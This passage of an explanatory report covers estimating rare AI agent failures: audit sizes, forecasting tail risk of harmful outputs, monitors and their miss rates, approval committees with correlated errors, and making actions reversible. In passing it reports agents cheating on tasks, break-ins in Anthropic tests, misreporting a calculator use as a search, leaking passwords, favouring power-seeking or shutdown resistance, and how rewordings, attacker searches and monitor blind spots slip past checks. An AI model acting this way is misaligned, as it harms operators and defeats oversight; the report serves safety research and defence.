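A more informative summary would be the share of variants in which every run was clean. At a cheating rate of 18.6%, like that of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 36% of variants will be clean in all five runs if the cheating is spread evenly. If the model always cheats in some variants and never in the rest, 81% will be. In the second case, an operator could remove most of the risk by keeping the agents away from a few kinds of task, whereas in the first the operator would need a better model or fewer runs.

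### Can other evidence replace a larger audit?

Developers judge a model by what they know about its training as well as by audits, and the optimists whose argument opened this discussion think this knowledge justifies confidence in every copy. Prior knowledge can replace a lot of testing. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that a model never leaks a password, and thinks that otherwise it has a flaw that makes it leak 10% of the time. If 100 trials produce no leaks, the probability of the flaw falls from 1% to less than 1 in 3 million, which is low enough for almost any deployment.

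This works because the developer has ruled out any rate between zero and 10%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a subtler flaw that causes a leak one time in 1,000. The same audit would miss that flaw 90% of the time. With 1,000 copies, the risk of a leak after a clean audit would be about 0.6%, almost all of it from the subtler flaw. So the disagreement is largely about whether a well-trained model could plausibly misbehave rarely rather than never. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests suggest that it could, since the audits before release had found no sign of misconduct that severe.

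Kaur's formula shows how much a decision can depend on prior belief. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Someone who starts with even odds needs 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Someone who starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of safety needs none. That belief may be reasonable, but it does not come from the audit.

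More discriminating tests are a stronger reply. The model described earlier misbehaves 80% of the time in one rare situation and never otherwise, so its average rate is 0.1%. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 clean trials if an auditor samples ordinary tasks, but only two if the auditor can recreate the situation, because such a model would pass both only 4% of the time. Developers can also estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs by extrapolating from more common signs of it.

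Kaur generalises the point to any attempt to provoke misconduct. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 0.1%. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed attempts together would be slightly weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case. Judging a test therefore requires knowing how often it raises a false alarm against models that are safe enough, as well as how often it succeeds against unsafe ones.

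Both numbers are hard to get. To measure how often the attackers succeed against an unsafe model, testers need a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that companies often build such models but almost never publish the result. The estimate is too favourable if the real model notices the test and behaves better than usual. Trials are also easy to overcount. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the answer to the last, has made one attempt and must start afresh to make a second. A clean result from two trials in a known situation does not cover situations that nobody has thought of.

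An operator can also avoid relying on a sample by checking every action in deployment, but then needs to know how often the check fails. For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers used a language model to read each agent's complete record and label both whole runs and single actions as cheating or not. They tested this monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed. They treat its counts as lower bounds because it may still have missed some.

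If the monitor blocks an action before it takes effect, the leak rate and the monitor's miss rate multiply, which makes the testing manageable. The 1,000 instances discussed earlier needed 58,400 clean trials to show a 5% risk of a leak on one day. With a monitor, 3,000 clean trials can show that the leak rate is no more than 0.1%. If the monitor also catches all of about 60 planted leaks, its miss rate is probably no more than 5%. Together, these limits put the risk of an undetected leak at about 5%, with at least 90% confidence that both hold.

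The planted leaks have to resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure. A monitor that catches every obvious leak can still miss every subtle one. It can also accept the agent's mistaken reasoning, as the monitor in Anthropic's test did. If the monitor misses half of the real leaks instead of 5%, the risk on a given day could be as high as 39%.

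## Estimating rare behaviour from ordinary test samples

An audit that finds no failures is weak evidence about rare ones, partly because it records only whether each answer was bad. Two models can both pass 1,000 trials even if one came close to failing several times and the other never did. If testers measure how close each input came to producing a failure, they can try to estimate the risk from inputs too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues published a method for this in February 2025. Later work has made the measurements more efficient and shown where the estimates are inaccurate.

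### Three measures of risk

The method starts from the elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that an input $x$ produces the behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same input. If the behaviour is writing one specific sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives each token.

Testing a model on one answer per input can miss rare behaviour that repeated sampling would reveal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74%. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference between the two models that the usual single-answer test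 did not show.

Jones and colleagues use three measures. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability, and the aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer. The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs that produce the behaviour routinely, meaning that their elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that answer $i$ is bad. This is the failure probability of a series system with unequal members, because $p_i$ can differ between answers and the deployment is safe only if every answer is.

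### From a thousand inputs to a million

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test input.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. A probability of 1 in 10 billion becomes −3.1, 1% becomes −1.5 and 50% becomes 0.4.
3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 inputs, about one input in 1,000 should reach the highest score, two in 1,000 the second highest, and so on. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\psi$, fit a straight line $\ln S = a\psi + b$ to the ten highest scores.
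4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. For $n$ inputs, set $S = 1/n$, which gives $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert this score back into a probability.

If the line is correct, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs divides the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two.

| Inputs | Typical highest elicitation probability |
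|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

A test of 1,000 inputs with one answer each would almost certainly produce no bad answers. But by the same line, a million inputs would produce about six on average, so the aggregate risk (the chance of at least one bad answer) is above 99%. More than 99% of those bad answers would come from inputs rarer than one in 1,000, so averaging the probabilities measured in the test would miss almost all of the risk.

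The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which deals with the largest of many random values, such as the highest flood in a century. Averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution. The largest values, suitably rescaled, tend towards one of three families of distributions, if they settle into a stable shape at all. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high level is

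$$S(\psi) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ are constants. Each further step up in score divides the share of inputs that reach it by the same factor, which makes $\ln S$ a straight line.

The theory does not determine which family applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family because they see drawing more inputs and keeping the worst as a kind of optimisation similar to training. In training, a model's error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but it does not prove that the Gumbel family applies. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) also point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that normally distributed scores belong to the Gumbel family but have a curved tail, so a line fitted to a small test can be wrong even if the family is right.

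### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from 2024, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, a model trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers then measured how likely each request was to produce one particular harmful sentence. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which means it extrapolates from typical inputs.

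Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The next table gives average errors across all test sizes, except for aggregate risk, where the errors come from tests of 1,000 requests. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of 2 means it was wrong by a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Baseline |
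|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which seems large given the 86%. Across all test sizes, 72% of the worst-query forecasts for harmful instructions were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

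For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. In the same test, the line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, while the baseline underestimated it 72% of the time. Typical inputs evidently don't predict the worst ones well, even when both come from the same source.

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment that is closer to a population of agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that prepare a model for a job in sales or medicine, for example. Under each prompt, the model answered two-option questions in which one option involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose that option.

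The line's forecasts of the highest such probability were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, the line was off by 14 points and the baseline by 18. When the researchers scored each prompt on ten questions together instead of one, the two methods did about equally well. Choices between two written options may also be a poor guide to what an agent does in a long task.

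Each deployment in these experiments was at most 1,000 times as large as its test, because the researchers needed to know the true answer. Extrapolating from thousands of inputs to billions may work, but these experiments did not test it.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model produces one fixed sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every input takes a lot of compute. But a model can word the same harmful advice in many ways. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They use importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between that version and the original.

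To make the unsafe version, they find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing requests, and partly remove it. They then draw $k$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_k$ from this version and calculate

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(o_i)}{Q(o_i)}\,B(o_i).$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the answer under the original and the unsafe version, and $B$ is 1 if a judge model labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably contain no harmful ones. A sample of 500 from the unsafe version would contain about 250, each counting for about 1/5,000, so the average over all 500 answers would give the right estimate of 1 in 10,000.

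The correction becomes erratic if the two versions differ too much. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe version close to the original, for example by letting it write only the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the unsafe version in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by sampling only from the original and devoting more of the sampling to half-written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

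Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could also measure how much wording affects the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about belittling someone, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's elicitation probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. If 1,000 copies received that request, the rewording would raise the chance of at least one harmful answer from about 1 in 200 million to about 78%.

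They then tested whether such estimates predict the risk from unseen inputs. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of inputs with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new inputs exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and their predictions for the other 70% were accurate. This was a much easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the unseen set was little more than twice as large as the sample, and rewordings of the same request could fall in both. Angell and colleagues also used the measured shares directly, without fitting a line, so the formula gives zero risk for any level above the highest one in the sample.

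### If deployment inputs differ from the test

All these forecasts assume that test inputs resemble those in deployment. Replaying real conversations is one way to make them similar. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. Their forecasts of how often various kinds of misconduct would occur after release were off by a median factor of 1.5.

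*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the observed rate was 35.2. Such large errors arose mainly because the simulation did not fully reproduce the real system, including its tools. Changes in what users asked would by themselves have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

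That is encouraging only for fairly common behaviour. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about once in 200,000 messages, and says such risks still need separate analysis. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still differ greatly in their most dangerous members.

Artificially generated test inputs have the opposite problem. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers, using only the models' replies. As few as 200 evaluations were enough, but the prompts came from a mathematical procedure, not from users, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

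If deployment inputs differ from test inputs, a forecast of low risk is only weak evidence of safety. A warning can still be valid, because an input that is dangerous in the test is also dangerous in deployment if anyone sends it. An operator can allow for a limited difference by making the forecast for more inputs. If risky inputs are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis supports using ten times as many.

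### If the tail bends or breaks

A straight line through the ten highest scores also fails if the test happens to contain none of the riskiest kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a small model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time, and the line would then describe only the milder attacks. A deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one about 94% of the time.

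The errors were similar with real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations, where the behaviour was starting the answer with an offensive word. For each of 11 models, the forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true worst-query risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These tests used only 44 prompts, and the errors can change direction with a larger test. For a similar measure in one of the models, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000.

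Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk scores follow a straight line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak far less likely. In the first attempts with real prompts, the training broke the models, which answered mostly in asterisks. A gentler version kept them working and cut the squared error by a factor of about three. As with any training against a test, a model could learn to score well without becoming safer, so testers also need checks that were not used in training.

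When the tail doesn't follow the fitted line, the extrapolated number is unusable, but the test sample still gives a bound that doesn't depend on the line. If none of 1,000 independent test inputs has an elicitation probability above 1%, the rule of three implies that at most about 0.3% of similar inputs do. That bound is tight enough for most majority votes. However, a deployment of a million inputs could still include about 3,000 above the 1% threshold, so the bound can't certify an outcome that depends on the worst member.

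Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and using it to update the forecast. This could reveal a new kind of input early, unless the first such input causes the harm.

### If inputs are not independent

Copies of one model often face the same situation, so their inputs are not independent. In the invented example above, 1,000 copies with independent inputs have an aggregate risk of about 0.6%. If all of them receive the same random input, the risk falls to about 0.06%, but when a failure does occur, many copies may fail together.

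A forecast of low aggregate risk still holds under this kind of dependence if the forecast average elicitation probability is right, because the number of inputs times that average is still an upper limit on that risk. The forecast gives no such protection against many failures at once.

Dependence among the test inputs is a more serious problem. If the ten highest scores all come from rewordings of one request, the line fitted to them shows how the risk varies with the wording of that request but little about other requests. Testers can reduce this problem by counting each family of related inputs once, but this leaves fewer inputs for the forecast.

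### If someone searches for the worst input

A forecast for a million inputs assumes that they arrive at random. An attacker can use each answer to adjust the next attempt, and may find a one-in-a-million input within a hundred tries. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers of this kind. The effect of 25 innocent rewordings on Phi-4 suggests how much even a short search could achieve.

The forecast worst-query risk is at best a lower estimate of the risk an attacker could find with a capable search. A high forecast gives the operator good reason to withhold the shared password or add a safeguard, but a low one offers little reassurance, because the attacker can also send the best input found to every copy and needs it to work only once.

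Testers can search for bad inputs themselves, but Jones and colleagues warn that a search may find inputs so strange that no user would send them, or miss a weakness because it covered the wrong kinds of input. The first error exaggerates the danger in ordinary use, but the second is more serious when attackers are involved, since one missed input is enough for a worst-member outcome.

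## Requiring the agreement of several members

Even careful testing can miss the one input that makes a model misbehave. An operator can require several instances to approve an action, so that one misbehaving instance cannot cause harm alone. This turns a worst-member outcome into a threshold outcome, where harm occurs only if enough members approve the action. The same rule also lets wrongly cautious members stop useful actions.

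### Any one member, or all of them

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off in companies by comparing two extreme kinds of organisation. In a polyarchy, any member can approve a project alone, while in a hierarchy a project has to pass every level. Since people sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones, a polyarchy accepts more bad projects and a hierarchy misses more good ones.

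*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees in which at least $k$ of $n$ members must approve. If the members decide independently, the earlier formula for k-out-of-n failures gives the chance of acceptance, with approvals in place of failures. The table applies it to the five agents from the unilateralist's curse example. Each favours a harmful action with probability 0.159 and a good one with probability 0.841.

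| Approvals needed | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring three approvals instead of one prevents most of the harm and blocks only 3% of good actions. Requiring unanimity gives every agent a veto and blocks 58% of them. This is the reversed curse described earlier, and it gets worse as the population grows. If 1,000 instances must all agree, and each wrongly refuses one good action in 1,000, they will block 63% of good actions, the same as the chance that at least one of 1,000 instances leaks a shared password.

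The risk also depends on who may give the approvals. Suppose each of 1,000 instances favours a harmful action with probability 0.001 a day. If any two of them can authorise it together, the chance that it happens on a given day is 26%. If the operator instead assigns one reviewer to each proposal, and the reviewer wrongly approves it with probability 0.001, the chance falls to 0.1%.

A strict rule can look safe merely because it rejects nearly everything. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) reports a simulation in which three validators checked software tasks, each with 50% accuracy. Requiring unanimity let through 1.6% of bad tasks but rejected 87.6% of good ones. Requiring a majority let through 6.1% and rejected 64.9%. Requiring 67% approval gave the same results as unanimity, because 67% of three is slightly more than two, so all three validators had to approve.

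### How many approvals to ask for

According to Sah and Stiglitz, a majority is the best rule if members are equally prone to both errors and a randomly chosen proposal would on average bring neither gain nor loss. In general, the best number of approvals depends on

$$\beta = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,z_2}{\alpha\,z_1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of good proposals, $z_1$ the gain from a good one and $z_2$ the loss from a bad one. If good and bad proposals are equally common, $\beta$ is simply the damage from a bad one divided by the benefit of a good one.

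For the five agents in the table, requiring three approvals is best if $\beta$ is between about 0.2 and 5. Requiring four is best up to about 149, and requiring all five is best up to about 4,200. Above that, even five approvals are too little evidence, and the operator should not allow the action.

Larger committees need more approvals, but not proportionally more. Sah and Stiglitz find that if the two errors are equally likely, the best $k$ rises by about one for every two members added. They also account for the cost of each evaluation. A committee of five always makes five evaluations, while a hierarchy applying the same unanimity rule stops at the first refusal. In the example, the hierarchy makes on average about 1.2 evaluations of a harmful action and 3.6 of a good one.

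Some designs give only certain members a veto. Under a rule in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a proposal fails if any member with a veto rejects it or if total rejections reach a limit. Otherwise, the number of approvals it needs rises with the risk, and unresolved cases go to further review. A veto is worth giving only to a member whose judgement is better than the others'. If three of the five agents must approve an action, giving one agent a veto as well lowers the approval rate for harmful actions from 3.1% to 1.9%, but lowers the rate for good ones from 97% to 83%. Requiring a fourth approval instead would block about as many good actions and cut the rate for harmful ones to 0.3%.

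If evaluations cost nothing, an organisation could in theory avoid errors altogether. Sah (1991) compares this with the Moore–Shannon theorem, under which engineers can build a perfectly reliable system from infinitely many unreliable parts. Sah objects that the cost would be infinite. Evaluations by AI agents are cheap, but shared errors prevent the agents from avoiding errors altogether.

### Approval by members who share errors

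*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's analysis to members who make the same mistakes. Li and Hai asked 28 language models to approve or reject 1,557 items whose correct verdicts were known: factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Each model voted four times on each item, for a total of 174,384 votes.

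In their basic model, each member's vote depends on a hidden score,

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

and the member approves if the score is below some cut-off. $W$ is the same for all members, $\varepsilon_i$ is particular to member $i$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two members' scores. Adding members averages out the individual parts but leaves $W$ untouched. If each member is right with probability $q > \tfrac{1}{2}$, the error rate of a majority vote therefore approaches

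$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the committee grows, and never reaches zero. For open-weight models from different families, $\rho$ averaged about 0.6. With that correlation, a single agent from the example errs 15.9% of the time, and a majority of infinitely many would still err 9.8% of the time. (The correlation between the votes themselves is lower, about 0.35 in this example, which is close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured.)

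The same correlation raises the chance that a harmful action gets three approvals out of five from 3% to 12%, and the chance that it gets all five from 0.01% to 2.4%. It also reduces the share of good actions that a unanimity rule blocks from 58% to 38%, because a lone dissenter is rarer. The next table shows how the best rule for the five agents changes.

| Best rule | $\beta$ with independent errors | $\beta$ with a correlation of 0.6 |
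|---|---|---|
| 3 approvals | 0.19 to 5.3 | 0.63 to 1.6 |
| 4 approvals | 5.3 to 149 | 1.6 to 4.5 |
| 5 approvals | 149 to 4,200 | 4.5 to 26 |
| Never allow the action | above 4,200 | above 26 |

The last row matters most for irreversible harms. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, and a bad one does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good. Four approvals from independent members would then be enough to justify the action, but even a unanimous vote from correlated members would not.

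Copies of one model make an even worse committee. When Li and Hai sampled the same model several times, the median estimate of $\rho$ was 1.00, and a majority of three samples was hardly better than one sample. In a smaller test on factual claims, in which five models reasoned before voting, the estimate fell to 0.80. Approval by five copies with the same evidence is therefore little better than approval by one. Choosing models from different families does not guarantee independence either. After Li and Hai allowed for the models' ability, pairs from different families were not measurably more independent than pairs from the same family.

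Li and Hai used half the items to choose a voting threshold for each committee and the other half to test it. They weighted wrong approvals between a quarter and four times as heavily as wrong rejections. Thresholds based on these weights and the measured correlations cut the loss by about 16% compared with majority voting. About four-fifths of this reduction came from accounting for the weights. The reduction was about 20% for committees that included different models, but only 2% for copies of one model.

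A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of quality than a nearly unanimous one. If members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, nine approvals out of nine may mean that all nine missed the same flaw. In one of Li and Hai's examples, eight approvals out of nine are better evidence than nine.

The main experiment used one-word verdicts on test questions, and the harm from a catastrophe could lie far outside the range tested. The correlation estimates also needed substantial statistical adjustment. An operator should therefore measure the actual reviewers' errors on realistic cases rather than copy a threshold from these results.

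### Restraint without an approval rule

Sometimes nobody can impose an approval rule, for example when the agents belong to different companies. For such cases, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the group has no bias towards action or inaction.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three models for doing this. In the collective deliberation model, agents share their data and reasoning before they decide. This can be slow, and it doesn't help if the information might itself be dangerous to share. The meta-rationality model is the correction described earlier, in which each agent sets itself a stricter threshold for acting. In the moral deference model, agents keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, to an existing law or custom, or to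 one member. They summarize this last model as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Even an arbitrary choice of decision-maker helps. If only the tallest of the five agents may act, the harmful action goes ahead 16% of the time instead of 58%. A majority vote would work better but requires the agents to communicate. If they cannot, each can imagine a vote and act only if it expects a majority in favour. Copies of one model might predict one another well, although an instance in an unusual situation could wrongly assume that the others would agree with it.

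Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the result may favour action, because people who thought the action a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. An operator of AI agents can avoid this by giving votes to reviewers that cannot carry out the action.

The principle addresses honest misjudgements, but a member can still ignore it and act alone. Where an operator controls the agents, software that blocks the action until enough members approve it is therefore the stronger protection.

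### When more guards mean less security

Adding reviewers can also create new ways to fail. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why adding guards could make the sites less secure.

The first is common-mode error, a fault in one component that disables all the others. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan considers an aircraft that can fly on one engine, and assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. If each engine fails on 1% of flights, the risk of a crash is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. The third engine raises the risk because it adds little protection as a spare and is another engine whose failure could destroy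 the rest.

A guard can be an insider who helps the attackers. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, one database attributes 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities to the guards. An AI reviewer can become an insider too. If it needs a password to check how other instances use that password, one more instance can leak it. Reviewers should therefore be able to refuse an action without being able to perform it.

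Sagan's second reason is that people shirk when they expect others to do the job. In one of his calculations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 84% effective together, and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had published data on how strong this effect is. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, five guards are 92% effective together, and adding more reduces this only slowly.

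Human approvers of AI actions can shirk as well. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without thinking. AI reviewers may instead copy each other's votes, since agents in the experiments described earlier often adopted their peers' answers. An operator can guard against this by collecting each reviewer's vote before that reviewer sees the others.

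The third reason is overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because a backup exists. Sagan explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Managers approved a launch in unusually cold weather partly because a second rubber seal backed up the first, but the cold weakened both. Others blame pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of risk. An operator might make the same mistake by giving agents riskier permissions because a second agent checks their work.

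Bunn accepts the warning but points out that extra guards, though they add possible traitors, also bring benefits. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among 20 would probably make little difference. With a larger force, an organisation can also require that two people always be present, as is routine in handling nuclear weapons, and that they agree.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Common-mode error made adding guards counterproductive, shirking mostly wasted the added guards' effort, and overcompensation did no damage unless common-mode error was also present. Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation on Sagan's hypotheses, so it cannot show how often extra guards backfire in practice.

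### Making actions reversible

An operator can also let members act alone and undo the harmful actions afterwards. Suppose any of the five agents may act, but the operator reverses 95% of harmful actions before they do damage. Harm then occurs 2.9% of the time, about the same as with three approvals, and almost all good actions still go ahead. This works only if somebody notices the action in time and correctly judges it harmful.

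Many actions cannot be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions that must hold to restore an earlier state exactly: a complete record of that state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools available to AI agents into five classes. They judged that 333 of the tools change nothing. Of the other 203, they put 115, or 57%, in the least recoverable class. When Sufi reviewed a sample of these draft ratings with the help of AI, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others moved to a less recoverable class.

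Undoing one member's action can also damage the work of others. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased someone else's later changes. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore proposes labelling every change with the task that caused it, so an operator can cancel one agent's task without cancelling another's.

A system has to prepare to undo an action before taking it, because the action may destroy the information needed to undo it, as deleting a database does. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool first saves whatever it would need to reverse its effect. Some actions, such as payments and emails to outsiders, cannot be reversed, so the system delays them until the agents ahead in its ordering have committed their work. Such precautions still seem uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found rollback to be the rarest of the capabilities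 it examined, especially for effects outside the agent's own system.

How much of an agent's work is reversible depends on its tools, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an operator can assess this before a task begins. The operator can make more of the work reversible by giving agents a tool that moves files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, or one that drafts emails without sending them. Members can then do reversible work alone, and only the remaining actions need approval.

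These protections take time. *Cordon* (2026) tested a system that holds back an agent's changes until they are approved, and the average task took 22.7% longer when every request was granted. Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of requests. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs, their method would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. But their method caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, while the simpler rule caught it in 18. Their method caught the other 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

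A backup or a vote does little to protect the shared password, because an instance that can see the password can reveal it in any message. The operator can instead provide a tool that logs in for the instances without showing them the password. An instance could still misuse the login, but the operator can require approval for dangerous commands and withdraw access after the first sign of trouble.
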